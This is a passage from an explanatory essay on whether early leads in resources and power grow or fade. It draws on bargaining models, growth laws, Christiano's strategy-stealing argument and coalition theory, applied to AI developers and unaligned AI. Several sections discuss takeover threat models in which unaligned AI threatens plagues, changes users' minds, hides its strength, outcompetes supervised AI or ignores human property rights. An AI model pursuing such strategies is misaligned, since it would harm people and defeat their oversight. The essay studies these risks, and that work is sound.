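Members of the other group learn to expect higher demands from the powerful agent and come to expect them from everyone in its group. In a population of ten, one powerful member made it more likely that its whole group would end up demanding 6 while the other group accepted 4. The effect was larger when that member had a better outside option. A powerful agent can also get worse terms than a weaker one because a convention has formed against its group.

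The effect depends on agents generalising from one member of a group to another. When LaCroix and O'Connor gave everyone a fixed partner from the start, only the powerful members benefited. In another version, agents met at random for 100 rounds before getting a fixed partner, and powerful members had an outside option of 4.5. In that version, 90 percent of the powerful members ended up demanding 6, and so did 31 percent of the others in their group, about twice as many as when power was equal. AI agents might produce a similar pattern if they could recognise which company's model they were dealing with and treated all copies of that model alike.

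LaCroix and O'Connor also suggest that this advantage could grow over repeated bargains, because better terms make a group's members richer, which improves their outside options in the next bargain.

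## Does an early lead in resources grow, persist or fade?

Suppose North gains 70 million from a deal over the lake and West gains 30 million. Both can invest the money in boats, schools or dams. If North's larger sum also earns a higher return, its advantage will grow with every deal. If another boat adds less for North than for West, the advantage may shrink, even though North keeps getting richer.

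### How shares change

Let xᵢ be agent i's resources, X the total, and sᵢ = xᵢ/X agent i's share. A fraction's growth rate is the growth rate of its numerator minus that of its denominator. Here the denominator grows at the average of all the agents' growth rates, weighted by their shares. If gᵢ is agent i's growth rate and ḡ is this average, then

rate of change of sᵢ = sᵢ × (gᵢ − ḡ)

An agent's share therefore rises only if it grows faster than average. Small differences in growth add up over time. According to the funder Coefficient Giving, income per head in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. A gap of 0.7 percentage points in annual growth is enough to produce this change.

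The earlier equations for cultural transmission and the naming game have the same form.

Whether an early lead grows, persists or fades depends on how an agent's percentage growth rate changes with its resources. Suppose a leader starts with 1.5 units of resources and a follower with 1, and they don't trade, fight or copy each other. If each agent's resources increase in proportion to what it already has, both grow at the same percentage rate, so the ratio stays at 1.5 and the leader keeps 60 percent of the total.

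If the increase is instead proportional to the square of an agent's resources, an agent twice as large has twice the growth rate. This is an example of *increasing returns*, in which resources grow at a faster rate the more of them an agent has. Choose the unit of time so that an agent with 1 unit of resources starts out growing at a rate of 1. An agent that starts with x₀ then has

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

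The leader's resources become infinite at t = 2/3, when the follower has only tripled, so the leader's share reaches one in finite time.

If an agent's resources increase in proportion to their square root, larger agents grow more slowly in percentage terms, and x(t) = (√x₀ + t/2)². At t = 10, the leader has 38.7 units and the follower has 36.0. The gap has widened from 0.5 to 2.7 units, but the leader's share of the total has fallen to 52 percent and keeps falling towards 50 percent.

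| Time | Leader's share, proportional growth | Leader's share, square | Leader's share, square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 75% | 58% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 86% | 58% |
| 0.65 | 60% | 95% | 58% |
| 10 | 60% | – | 52% |

No real economy can become infinite, so anyone who predicts a runaway lead also has to say how far growth can go before it reaches a limit. Under the square law, the leader has 90 percent of the total once the follower has grown by a factor of 2.7. If growth were instead proportional to resources raised to the power of 1.1, which still gives increasing returns, the follower would have to grow by a factor of about nine million before the leader had 90 percent. Mild increasing returns may therefore never lead to dominance in practice.

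A head start also matters less if the agents' growth rates differ persistently. If the leader starts with 50 percent more resources and grows by 2 percent a year while the follower grows by 3 percent, the follower catches up in a little over 40 years, and its share of their combined resources then keeps rising towards 100 percent.

### Chance alone can leave one owner

Wealth can concentrate even among agents with equal skill and, on average, equal luck. *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition* (Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues, 2015) analyses the *yard-sale model*, in which randomly chosen pairs of agents trade. When one agent overpays, the other gains a fixed fraction of the poorer agent's wealth. A fair coin decides which agent gains.

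Suppose two agents have 100 each and the fraction is 20 percent. After the first trade, one has 120 and the other 80. The next trade is over 20 percent of 80, which is 16. If the poorer agent wins, the two have 104 and 96, so they aren't level even though each has won once. As long as an agent stays poorer, a win and a loss leave it with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it had. The richer agent risks a smaller fraction of its wealth each time and can survive a longer run of losses. In an earlier paper, Boghosian and two co-authors proved that inequality in this model keeps rising until one agent owns everything.

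The agent that ends up with all the wealth needn't be the one that began richest. Every trade is fair, so an agent's expected wealth never changes. Since each agent ends up with everything or nothing, its chance of getting everything must equal its initial share. If the lake countries traded like this, North would have a 40 percent chance of ending up with all the wealth, and each of the others 20 percent. One country would certainly come to dominate, but there would be a 60 percent chance that it wasn't North.

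Boghosian and colleagues then add redistribution. Every agent pays a tax at rate τ on its wealth, and everyone gets an equal part of the proceeds. They also let wealth improve an agent's odds. The coin now favours the richer agent by an amount proportional to the difference in wealth, and ζ measures how strong this advantage is. In a large population, the richest agent's long-run share is

0 if ζ ≤ τ, and 1 − τ/ζ if ζ > τ

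The share equation helps explain the formula. The richest agent can only win what the others still own. If its share is s, its advantage makes that share grow at a rate of ζ(1 − s), while the tax shrinks it at a rate of τ. These rates balance at s = 1 − τ/ζ. If the advantage is twice as strong as redistribution, the richest agent ends up with half of all wealth. If redistribution is at least as strong as the advantage, no agent keeps a noticeable share. In simulations with between 64 and 512 agents, the results moved closer to the formula as the number of agents grew, so the formula may be a poor guide to small groups, such as four countries around a lake.

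It's harder to say where real economies stand. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one agent has everything. For wealth, it is between 0.6 and 0.8 in most countries. Boghosian and colleagues suggest that a value above 0.6 probably means that a tiny group holds a fixed fraction of all wealth, unless redistribution is very low. But by their fitted curve, a τ of about 0.12 per transaction produces a Gini of 0.6 without any advantage for the rich, and they concede that τ is difficult to relate to data. The model also has no production or consumption, whereas real trade usually leaves both sides better off. It shows that fair odds don't prevent dominance, but it can't be used to estimate how quickly wealth concentrates in a growing economy.

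### Patient agents and accurate forecasters

An agent's values can also affect how fast it grows. Suppose North and West live entirely off investments with the same return. North keeps 96 percent of its wealth invested each year and spends the rest, while West keeps 97 percent invested. Whatever the return, West's wealth grows by about 1 percent a year relative to North's. If North starts with 1.5 times West's wealth, West catches up after 39 years and has 99 percent of their combined wealth after 500.

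Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient households would end up owning all the capital, and Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. The households in Becker's model differ in patience, never change, earn wages and can't borrow against future wages. The interest rate settles at the level where the most patient households are just willing to keep their capital, while everyone else prefers to spend theirs. The less patient households still earn wages, so the most patient own all the capital but don't get all the income.

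Patient values can gain influence this way even if nobody's values change. North's people may care just as much about enjoying the lake now, but fewer resources go toward that aim. North could protect its share by saving as much as West, but it would have to give up some of that enjoyment.

Accurate beliefs can have the same effect as patience. Suppose North thinks wet and dry years are equally likely, while West correctly gives wet years a probability of 70 percent. Every year they bet on the weather, each splitting its money between the two outcomes in proportion to the probabilities it assigns them. A wet year multiplies West's wealth relative to North's by 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and a dry year multiplies it by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. With seven wet years in ten, West gains about 9 percent a year on North and makes up a 1.5-to-1 deficit in about five years.

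Lawrence Blume and David Easley proved a general version in 2006. If agents are equally patient, total resources stay within bounds and agents can bet on every event, those with accurate beliefs eventually drive out the rest, whatever their attitude to risk. An inaccurate agent can survive if it is patient enough to make up for its mistakes. If agents can't bet on some events, accurate agents may lose, for instance because a wrong belief leads a rival to save more.

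### A shared machine that favours the better forecaster

Similar arithmetic applies to a machine that acts for two parties. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considers two players with different values and beliefs who build one together. They want its policy to be *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy would be better for one player without being worse for the other, each judging by their own beliefs. Such a policy maximises

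w₁ × (player 1's expected utility) + w₂ × (player 2's expected utility)

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are the players' priorities at the start.

The machine shifts its efforts towards the values of whichever player better predicts its observations. This happens because a player's expected utility is an average over everything the machine might observe, weighted by how likely that player thinks each observation is. Once the machine has observed something, a player's priority is therefore proportional to their original weight times the probability they had given to that observation.

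Suppose such a machine runs the sluice for North and West, with priorities of 60 and 40 percent and the weather forecasts above. After seven wet years and three dry ones, West has about 60 percent of the priority and North 40. North had a good reason to agree to this in advance, because it was giving up priority in futures it considered less likely in return for more priority in those it considered more likely.

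Critch assumes that both players know the machine's policy, that they know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and that the machine can choose at random between policies at the start. If the players have the same beliefs, the priority the machine gives each of them never changes. The result doesn't determine how much priority each player starts with, so a stronger bargainer could start with nearly all of it. It also requires that neither player rewrite the machine's policy later, although the player who is losing priority has an obvious motive to do so.

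### When capital no longer needs workers

As long as most income comes from wages, even people who owned all the capital would receive less than half of total income. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that AI could change this. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality keeps growing unless strong redistribution or shocks such as wars interrupt it.

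They think Piketty was wrong about the past because capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so adding capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages. This effect slows down whoever is ahead, as the square-root law does. Poor countries could also catch up by importing equipment that made their workers much more productive.

If machines could do all the work, additional capital would remain useful and wealth could grow in proportion to its size. If everyone had the same savings rate, returns and taxes, the ratios between fortunes would then stop changing. Inequality would settle at a high level, because wages would no longer offset the unequal ownership of capital. Trammell and Patel use an income Gini of 0.95 as an illustration, compared with 0.42 in the United States today and 0.63 in the most unequal country on record.

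They expect the gap to widen further because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Between 1980 and 2010, for example, the largest American university endowments earned the highest returns. The share of American corporate capital in private firms, which are closed to most small investors, has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

Trammell and Patel expect ownership to pass eventually to people who start out richest, save the most, and can bind their heirs to save as much. Risk also matters. Among agents with the same savings and investment opportunities, those who invest to maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth (the Kelly rule) are the most likely to end up with nearly everything. Investors who take less risk than this fall behind, and those who take more eventually lose too much.

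Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) discusses two of Trammell and Patel's claims, that labour's share of income will fall to zero and that a global progressive tax on capital will then be essentially the only way to contain inequality. The first claim requires nearly complete automation. Trammell and Patel themselves say that labour's share could even rise if important goods still needed human labour. The technology writer Ben Thompson, as summarised in Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, expects people to find new valuable work, as they did when farm employment fell.

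Thompson also doubts that property law would stay stable in a world where AI does everything. This seems the more serious objection, because a fortune can compound for centuries only if nobody confiscates it and no heir squanders it. Trammell and Patel think AI might make such losses rarer, but that is a prediction about politics that a model of saving can't establish.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

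Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, applies the square law to countries after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined here as AI and robots that can do mental and physical work. A country could then turn output into more workers, who would produce more output, so its growth might keep accelerating. If every country followed the same law in isolation, the largest would eventually produce more than 99 percent of world output without attacking anyone.

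Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth that much. An earlier report for the funder Open Philanthropy called explosive growth by 2100 "plausible but far from certain". Fast enough automation could bring increasing returns, but research might become harder, or a few tasks that machines can't do might hold back everything else.

Trade also changes which economy counts as the largest. Around the lake, North has 40 percent of income and each of the others has 20. Under the square law, if all four are isolated, North's output becomes infinite by the time the others have doubled theirs. If East, South and West trade freely enough to grow as one economy, their bloc has 60 percent to North's 40, the same 1.5-to-1 lead as in the first example, and it outgrows North.

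A country would therefore need to produce more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share of the world economy grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. (A share of a quarter can't grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's by eight, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

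Even a country with most of the world's output can't make everything it needs. For example, no country could produce advanced computer chips alone without a large temporary loss of output. Davidson thinks a leader might accept this loss if its economy were doubling every year or faster, or might withdraw from trade gradually.

Copying is a bigger obstacle. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades partly because they could adopt existing technology. Rivals can train their models on the outputs of a leader's AI and take apart any robot they manage to buy. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most factories and workers are. The first self-replicating robots might well come from German factories that follow instructions from American AI. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large,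 coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading, and is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

Members of a winning bloc might also fear being outgrown next. If 51 of 100 equal agents outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A bloc that foresees this might prefer not to outgrow the 49 in the first place, unless a shared ideology or binding commitments hold it together.

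A single company would face less of a coordination problem but would start with far less capital. In Davidson's example, a company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI acquires physical capital worth $1 trillion, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. The company's capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's within nine months. Davidson originally estimated a doubling time of about a year after AGI. At that rate, overtaking would take nearly nine years, but Davidson later came to see much faster doubling as more plausible.

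### Leads among AI developers

So far, leads in AI capability have been short. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests of language models into one score. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed 17 times after February 2024, and that the median leader held it for about seven weeks.

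The count includes cases where a company's new model replaced its own previous leader, so it overstates how often the lead passed between companies. ProPakistani described Claude Fable 5's rise to first place in June 2026 as Anthropic's first lead since 2024.

Some of the changes may also be smaller than the index can measure. At the time, Claude Fable 5 appeared to be one point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. In a later table, Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, and the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 158 to 170.

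Leads became shorter as AI progress sped up. Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If AI-assisted research were already compounding the leader's advantage, we would expect leads to get longer. Whatever caused the acceleration seems to have helped several companies.

A moderate compounding effect could still have gone undetected. A company whose research went 20 percent faster than its rivals' would gain only about 3 points a year on them, well within the uncertainty of a single score. For most of this period, AI may also have done too little of the research for an advantage to build up. The index measures what models can do, so it could miss a growing lead in revenue or computing power.

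Countries' positions have been more stable than those of models. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, and by seven on average. But the technology spreads quickly. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have been an average of four months behind the best closed ones.

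The effect of a seven-month lag depends on the speed of growth. Suppose one economy follows exactly the same path as another, seven months later. If output doubles every 30 years, as it roughly has in recent history, the leader is about 1 percent ahead. If output doubles every year, the leader has 1.5 times as much as the follower, and if it doubles every month, 128 times as much. So even if rapid copying keeps the lag short, the leader may still have a much larger share of resources. But if growth eventually stops at some physical limit, the follower catches up seven months after the leader stops growing, unless the leader has used its advantage to prevent that.

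## Can a majority keep its share by copying whatever works for its rivals?

Copying a leader's technology can keep a follower from falling far behind, and it might even let a group that already has most of the resources keep its share. If agents with a common goal hold 99 percent of all resources and a rival with a different goal holds 1 percent, the majority could use the rival's methods on a larger scale and expect to keep its 99 percent. Jessica Taylor proved that this works in a certain class of games. Later debate has mostly been about how closely the real world resembles those games.

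### Ninety-nine groups against one

In Taylor's games, every player chooses an action, and the players then divide a fixed total into nonnegative shares that add up to one. Something nobody knows in advance, such as next year's weather, may also affect the division. The game is *symmetric*, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares and nothing else changes. The players' identities therefore don't affect their shares.

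Taylor proves that if a coalition has at least k/(k + 1) of the players, where k is a whole number, and knows its rival's strategy, it can secure an expected share of at least k/(k + 1).

Suppose a game has 1,000 players and the rival coalition has 10 of them. The other 990, the majority, split into 99 groups of 10. The rival may leave some of its choices to chance, so its strategy is a probability distribution over what its 10 members do. Each of the 99 groups draws its actions from the same distribution, independently of the others. All 100 groups then follow the same strategy, and the rules are the same for every player, so every group has the same expected share. The shares add up to one, so each group's expected share is 1/100 and the majority's is 99/100.

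The majority keeps its share only on average. If one group, chosen at random, ends up with everything, the majority's expected share is still 99 percent, but it has a 1 percent chance of getting nothing. The proof also treats the majority as a single party. If its 99 groups want different things, each can expect only 1 percent to go to its own goals.

To copy a rival, the majority needs to know the rival's strategy, but not the outcomes of any random choices the rival makes. When the number of possible actions is finite, the majority doesn't need to know the strategy either, because John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some randomised plan secures the same share against any strategy. But the whole majority may then have to coordinate on a secret, which a small rival could discover by spying, whereas copying only requires coordination within groups the size of the rival.

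### Why 60 percent of the players can count on only half

The guarantee depends on how many full-sized copies of the rival the majority can form. A coalition of 60 percent facing a rival of 40 percent can form only one copy, with a third of its members left over. The copy does as well as the rival on average, but the leftover players might get nothing.

| Majority's share of the players | Full copies of the rival | Expected share it can secure |
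|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 50% |
| 70% | 2 | 67% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 85% | 5 | 83% |
| 99% | 99 | 99% |

No strategy can improve on this in every game. Suppose North has two boats on the lake, and East, South and West have one each. Each boat chooses one of two bays. Boats in the more crowded bay pay a fee of 1 each, and boats in the less crowded bay split the fees equally. If all five choose the same bay, nobody pays. North sends one boat to each bay.

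If the other three all choose the upper bay, four boats pay, and North's boat in the lower bay collects 4. North gains 3 overall, and the other countries lose 3. If the three split up, three boats pay and the remaining two get 1.5 each, so North gains 0.5 and the others lose 0.5. Three of the five players together therefore lose a symmetric zero-sum game, even if they see North's choice first. Adding 1 to each boat's result and dividing by 5 turns the results into shares of a fixed total, of which the three can get at most half.

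East and South could also gain 0.5 by copying North and sending one boat to each bay. West would bear the losses from both pairs' gains.

A majority can do much better than its guarantee in other games. Suppose each of 100 players names one of 100 code words, and everyone who named the most popular word shares the prize. A coalition of 51 can secretly agree on a random word. The other 49 can only guess it, so they get less than 1 percent of the prize on average. A minority therefore can't count on any particular share.

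### The strategy-stealing assumption

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied Taylor's argument to a world where people control 99 percent of resources and *unaligned* AI, whose goals conflict with theirs, controls 1 percent. He assumed that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous strategy to gain about as much flexible influence. Influence is *flexible* if its owner can decide later what to use it for, as with money in a bank but not a factory that can make only paperclips. People need flexible influence because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

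In game theory, strategy-stealing means using a strategy that an opponent could have used, so people can do it without spying on the unaligned AI. Christiano imagines that people have their own AI systems, which search for good strategies in the same way as the unaligned AI does.

He gives several reasons to treat the assumption as a default. Most ways of gathering resources work for any goal, since agents with different goals can make the same investment and keep the returns. An agent can also gain influence by helping others who share its values, and a majority can copy this from a minority, but not the reverse. Finally, he thinks that present actions hardly change what is achievable in the very long run. Faster space settlement might save decades, but the relevant astronomical events take far longer. If so, apart from causing extinction, our decisions would mostly affect how much weight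 each set of values gets.

Christiano admits that this isn't a clean argument. He concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that we can basically act as if it were, and then study the exceptions. On the forum where he published the argument, 23 readers estimated the probability that this approximation is good enough. Most were more sceptical than he was, with a median estimate of 28 percent and only four estimates above 50 percent. These readers chose to take part, so this isn't a survey of experts.

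### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways the argument could fail. Threats and recklessness undermine the premise of a fixed total, because they can destroy what the players are dividing. Most of the others undermine symmetry.

Christiano considers AI alignment the most important obstacle to copying rivals' strategies. If developers can build very capable AI but can't make it pursue the goals they choose, then building it is a good strategy only for someone who happens to share its goals. Institutions could pose a similar problem. If large organisations work best when they pursue targets that are easy to measure, people with subtler aims can't use them as effectively. He worries less about this because he thinks institutions still depend heavily on the people in them.

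People are also fragile. They have to stay alive, if only to work out what they want, so an AI that doesn't need them could gain an advantage by threatening to release a plague or wreck an ecosystem. But AI depends on complex infrastructure, so it could instead be the more vulnerable side. If an AI serves whatever its user wants, a rival can also redirect it by changing the user's mind. People could protect themselves by avoiding almost all conversation, but few would accept that.

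Persuasion might favour simple values. For example, it could be easier to convince people to make the universe as complex as possible than to pursue a subtler goal, and people with subtler values couldn't then copy the campaign. Values also change between generations. A sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the future was unlikely to have them carried out. Christiano is fairly relaxed about such change, partly because later generations may be wiser, but he worries more about changes from genetic engineering or highly optimised arguments.

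Threats can make a small group as powerful as a large one. If 1 percent of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, the other 99 percent can't copy the threat. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is. Agents who don't mind risking the world's destruction can also use dangerous technologies that others avoid, but he doubts that this matters much, because it seems easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. When the computer engineer Wei Dai pointed out that some people might want everyone dead, for example to end suffering, Christiano agreed that they would have an advantage.

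Some values are easier to combine than others. AI systems with explicit goals might agree on a precise compromise and form one efficient coalition, while people who don't know what they want might fail to form 99 equally efficient ones. Christiano thinks people could manage with existing tools, such as dividing jointly earned resources fairly, voting on some of their uses, or holding a lottery for control and agreeing on limits before they know who wins.

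Finally, people care about many things besides the distant future. Suppose the AI spends all of its 1 percent on influencing the future, and people spend a tenth of their 99 percent. The AI's share of that spending is

1 / (1 + 0.1 × 99) = 1/10.9

or about 9 percent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and adds that the majority could win some of it back by taxing savers. That seems right if people set aside a tenth once and then manage it as patiently as the AI manages its own resources. If they keep consuming a larger fraction of their wealth every year, the AI's share goes on rising, as a more patient investor's does.

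### What unequal capability does to the proof

The proof works because two groups of the same size that do the same thing get the same result. Suppose instead that the rival achieves c times as much as everyone else with each unit of resources, and that influence is proportional to what each side achieves. With 1 percent of the resources, the rival's share of influence is

c / (c + 99)

A rival that is ten times as effective gets 9 percent, the same share as when people spent only a tenth of their resources on the future. A rival 99 times as effective gets half, and one 1,000 times as effective gets 91 percent.

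We could restore the symmetry by counting units of power instead of resources. But a rival that is 99 times as effective would then count as half of the players, and the theorem would guarantee the others only half. A majority of resources therefore protects its holders only if it is also close to a majority of power.

A gap in capability does less harm if the weaker side can buy what the stronger side has. In Anthropic's market, people represented by the weaker Claude model got worse terms, but in an open market they could have hired the stronger one. A gap is dangerous when the weaker side can't acquire the ability, or can't trust it to serve their own goals. This is why Christiano's argument depends heavily on alignment.

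It also leaves open how people would reach the favourable starting point. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, agreed that people who had solved alignment, held 99 percent of resources and didn't fight among themselves would probably keep their share. But he usually worries about scenarios in which developers deploy AI without having solved alignment, and there he expects unaligned AI to get most of the resources.

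### Can people use strategies they don't understand?

Dai's main objection is that keeping an AI under its user's control conflicts with letting it compete. Christiano wants AI that serves its user's short-term preferences, including the preference to stay in charge. But users make mistakes and may not recognise which resources will matter later. If the AI goes along with their mistakes, it will lose to an AI that plans for the long term without supervision.

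Christiano replied that he means a broad instruction, closer to acquiring flexible influence that the user can control than to starting a car company. A user who understands the general argument would want their AI to gather whatever capable rivals are gathering, so the AI can do this without the user identifying each resource.

Dai then compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may know that the opponent is taking better positions but be unable to stop it, except by handing every move to an AI that simply plays to win. Christiano had already said he wouldn't have much time to continue, and the exchange ended there. The chess example seems to me the stronger argument against close supervision, but it doesn't rule out strategy-stealing by an AI that people have good reason to trust with the details.

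Dai also suggested that an unaligned AI's best way to gain resources might cause great suffering, or that the AI might deliberately choose such a method so that people couldn't copy it. Christiano answered that he wasn't sure whether an AI could make that choice deliberately.

In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes this worry from arms races, in which every side ends up worse off than necessary and so has a reason to agree to stop. Some agents might have no such reason. His main example is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent sooner. Agents that want galaxies for something else can copy this only by giving up that use. A locust wouldn't accept a ban on such waste, though even an AI that wants paperclips would.

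Carlsmith adds that agents may fall behind because they refuse to lie, take care that their successors share their values, or stop to think about whether they are making a mistake. He concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways. How much locusts would gain depends partly on whether attack or defence is easier in space, which nobody knows. One remedy is to keep locusts from arising or growing, but Carlsmith warns that the control this requires could itself lead to tyranny or stagnation.

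### When a small share is enough

Losing most of the resources may not be so bad for an agent that can trade. Suppose there are 100 plots of land around the lake, ten of them on the shore. A small group that wants nature reserves owns one shore plot, and everyone else owns the other 99. The group values all plots equally, while the others care only about the shore. If the group swaps its plot for the 90 inland ones, it goes from 1 percent to 90 percent of everything it could want, and the others get the last piece of shore.

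Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* applies this reasoning to the distant future. If most people want a pleasant society in our galaxy and a minority wants to create as much wellbeing as possible anywhere, the majority could take the Milky Way and the minority could take the other reachable galaxies. Groups may also differ in how patient they are or how much risk they accept, which gives them more opportunities to trade.

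The gains from trade shrink if everyone has a use for everything. If the others wanted the inland plots even slightly, they could offer the group two plots for its one, and the group would still gain. Trade helps least when both sides always consider twice the resources twice as good and want to use them differently. Forethought thinks such values could become more common as people grow richer and reflect more. Trade can help more if one use of the resources satisfies both sides, such as creating a society whose members are both very happy and very wise.

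Bargaining also makes extortion possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them to get resources from someone who does. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* adds that a majority might ban what a minority wants most, or that power might become too concentrated for trade to happen.

All of this assumes secure property rights. The owners of 99 plots might take the last one instead of paying for it. A single person today usually keeps their property even though they are far weaker than the rest of the world combined, because the rest of the world isn't one agent and most of its members want the law to protect their own property too. But powerful AI systems might not need a law that also protects people.

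*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that, without an outside enforcer, a much stronger AI cooperates when people can credibly punish it. People can also hold back future production, since nobody can steal what doesn't exist yet. This gives them leverage only while the AI wants what they produce.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, makes the objection precise. Bargaining guarantees each side only its outside option, and for people this could be less than they had before AI existed. In the model, people's payoff from a share x of all resources is

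1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive the resources are in human hands. Before AI, people have everything and s is 1. If AI raises s to 20, they need only 1/20 of the resources, or 5 percent, to be as well off as before. A small share is therefore enough, provided they can get it.

Now suppose the AI doesn't care about people and no longer needs anything from them. If the talks fail, it loses a fraction γ of what it could produce with all the resources. It will then give up at most a fraction γ to avoid conflict, so people can stay as well off as before only if

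1/s < γ

If s is 20, they must be able to destroy more than 5 percent of the AI's potential output. The same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a more capable AI's output, so meeting this threshold becomes harder as AI improves.

Mohseni considers several replies. The economist Robin Hanson hopes for a law that all sides accept, under which people could live off what they own. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that letting AI systems own property and make contracts would allow repeated trade, but they exclude the most capable systems, which might need nothing from people. Barnett argues that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni's own conclusion rests on the assumption that more capable AI will depend less on people, but that dependence might not end if new tasks for people keep appearing.

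## Can weaker agents combine to hold a stronger one in check?

A majority whose members want different things has trouble acting as one party. To restrain a stronger agent, weaker agents have to form a *coalition*, a set of agents that act together, and each member has to consider what its partners will do once the common rival is gone. In some models, a large alliance holds together because its members don't trust each other enough to form a smaller one.

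### Coalitions when nobody can enforce a promise

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin asked which coalitions last when allies can later expel each other. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a coalition's power is the sum of its members'. Any coalition with more than half of the total can expel everyone else, and the expelled agents lose their power permanently. The remaining agents divide the gains in proportion to their power. Every agent therefore wants to be in the remaining coalition and prefers that coalition to have as little total power as possible.

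Suppose East has 3 gunboats on the lake, South has 4, West has 5 and North has none. Any two of the three armed countries could expel the third. But if East and South expelled West, South could then use its larger fleet to expel East. East foresees this and refuses to join South against West. The weaker partner in every other pair has the same reason to refuse, so all three stay.

Now suppose North acquires 10 boats. The other three have 12 between them, so they can expel North, and they already know that their alliance is stable. North can't save itself by finding allies, because it has more boats than any two of the others combined and could expel one or two partners as soon as they had helped it win.

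Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin call a coalition *self-enforcing* if no smaller self-enforcing group inside it has more than half of the coalition's total power. Leaving aside exact ties, a single agent is always self-enforcing, a pair never is, and a trio is unless one member has more power than the other two combined. They prove that the agents end up in the self-enforcing coalition with the least total power among those strong enough to win. The table applies this rule to different sizes of North's fleet.

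| North's boats | Countries that stay | Countries that lose their place |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | North, East, South | West |
| 6 | East, South, West | North |
| 10 | East, South, West | North |
| 13 | North | East, South, West |

North is safe with 2 boats, loses everything with 6 or 10, and rules alone with 13. Strength is a liability here until it exceeds the others' combined strength. An agent with fewer rivals may need less strength to do this, so a country with 8 boats would rule alone beside neighbours with 3 and 4. An agent that understands this has a reason to hide its strength, or to build too quickly for the others to respond.

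West is secure as the strongest of three countries, but the other two no longer need it once North arrives, even though North has only 2 boats. A weak newcomer can therefore bring down a strong agent by giving the others an alternative partner.

Restraining the strongest agent also doesn't spread influence much. If each country's influence is proportional to its number of boats, expelling North when it has 10 boats lowers the effective number of countries from 3.2 to 2.9. The largest share of influence falls only from 45 to 42 percent.

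When agents have nearly equal power, the only stable coalition sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. In a group of five, three agents can expel the other two and remain stable. A group of seven stays together because three agents are too few to expel the other four, and any coalition of four, five or six would itself split. Influence can therefore end up with a few agents even when no agent began with a large advantage.

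### The worst shot in a three-way duel

Weak agents sometimes benefit without forming a coalition, because the strong ones fight each other first. In an old puzzle, three people fight a duel. One never misses, one hits 80 percent of the time, and one hits 50 percent. They draw lots for the order and take turns firing until only one is alive.

In a three-way duel, the two better shots aim at each other, since each is the other's greatest threat. The worst shot does best by firing into the air while both are alive, because if he hit one of them, the other would aim at him next. Once one of them is dead, he gets the first shot at the survivor. His chance of outliving both is 52 percent, compared with 30 percent for the best shot, who never misses, and 18 percent for the second-best.

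The advantage disappears if he is weak enough. If he hits only 10 percent of the time, his chance of survival falls to 11 percent, while the perfect shot's rises to 54 percent. He needs to hit more than about 36 percent of the time to have the best chance of the three. His advantage also depends on the other two being unable to agree to kill him first.

### When stolen wealth makes the thief stronger

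Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin assume that the winners don't take over the losers' power. In *Pillage and Property* (2006), the economist James Jordan studied games in which they can. Any coalition can rob a less powerful one at no cost. In one version, a coalition's power is its members' total wealth, so each robbery transfers power to the robbers and can change who is able to rob whom.

Suppose one agent has half of all wealth and two others have a quarter each. The rich agent could rob the second agent if the third stood aside. But it would then have three quarters of the wealth and could rob the third too, so the third agent helps defend the second. Together they have as much wealth as the rich agent, so the robbery fails.

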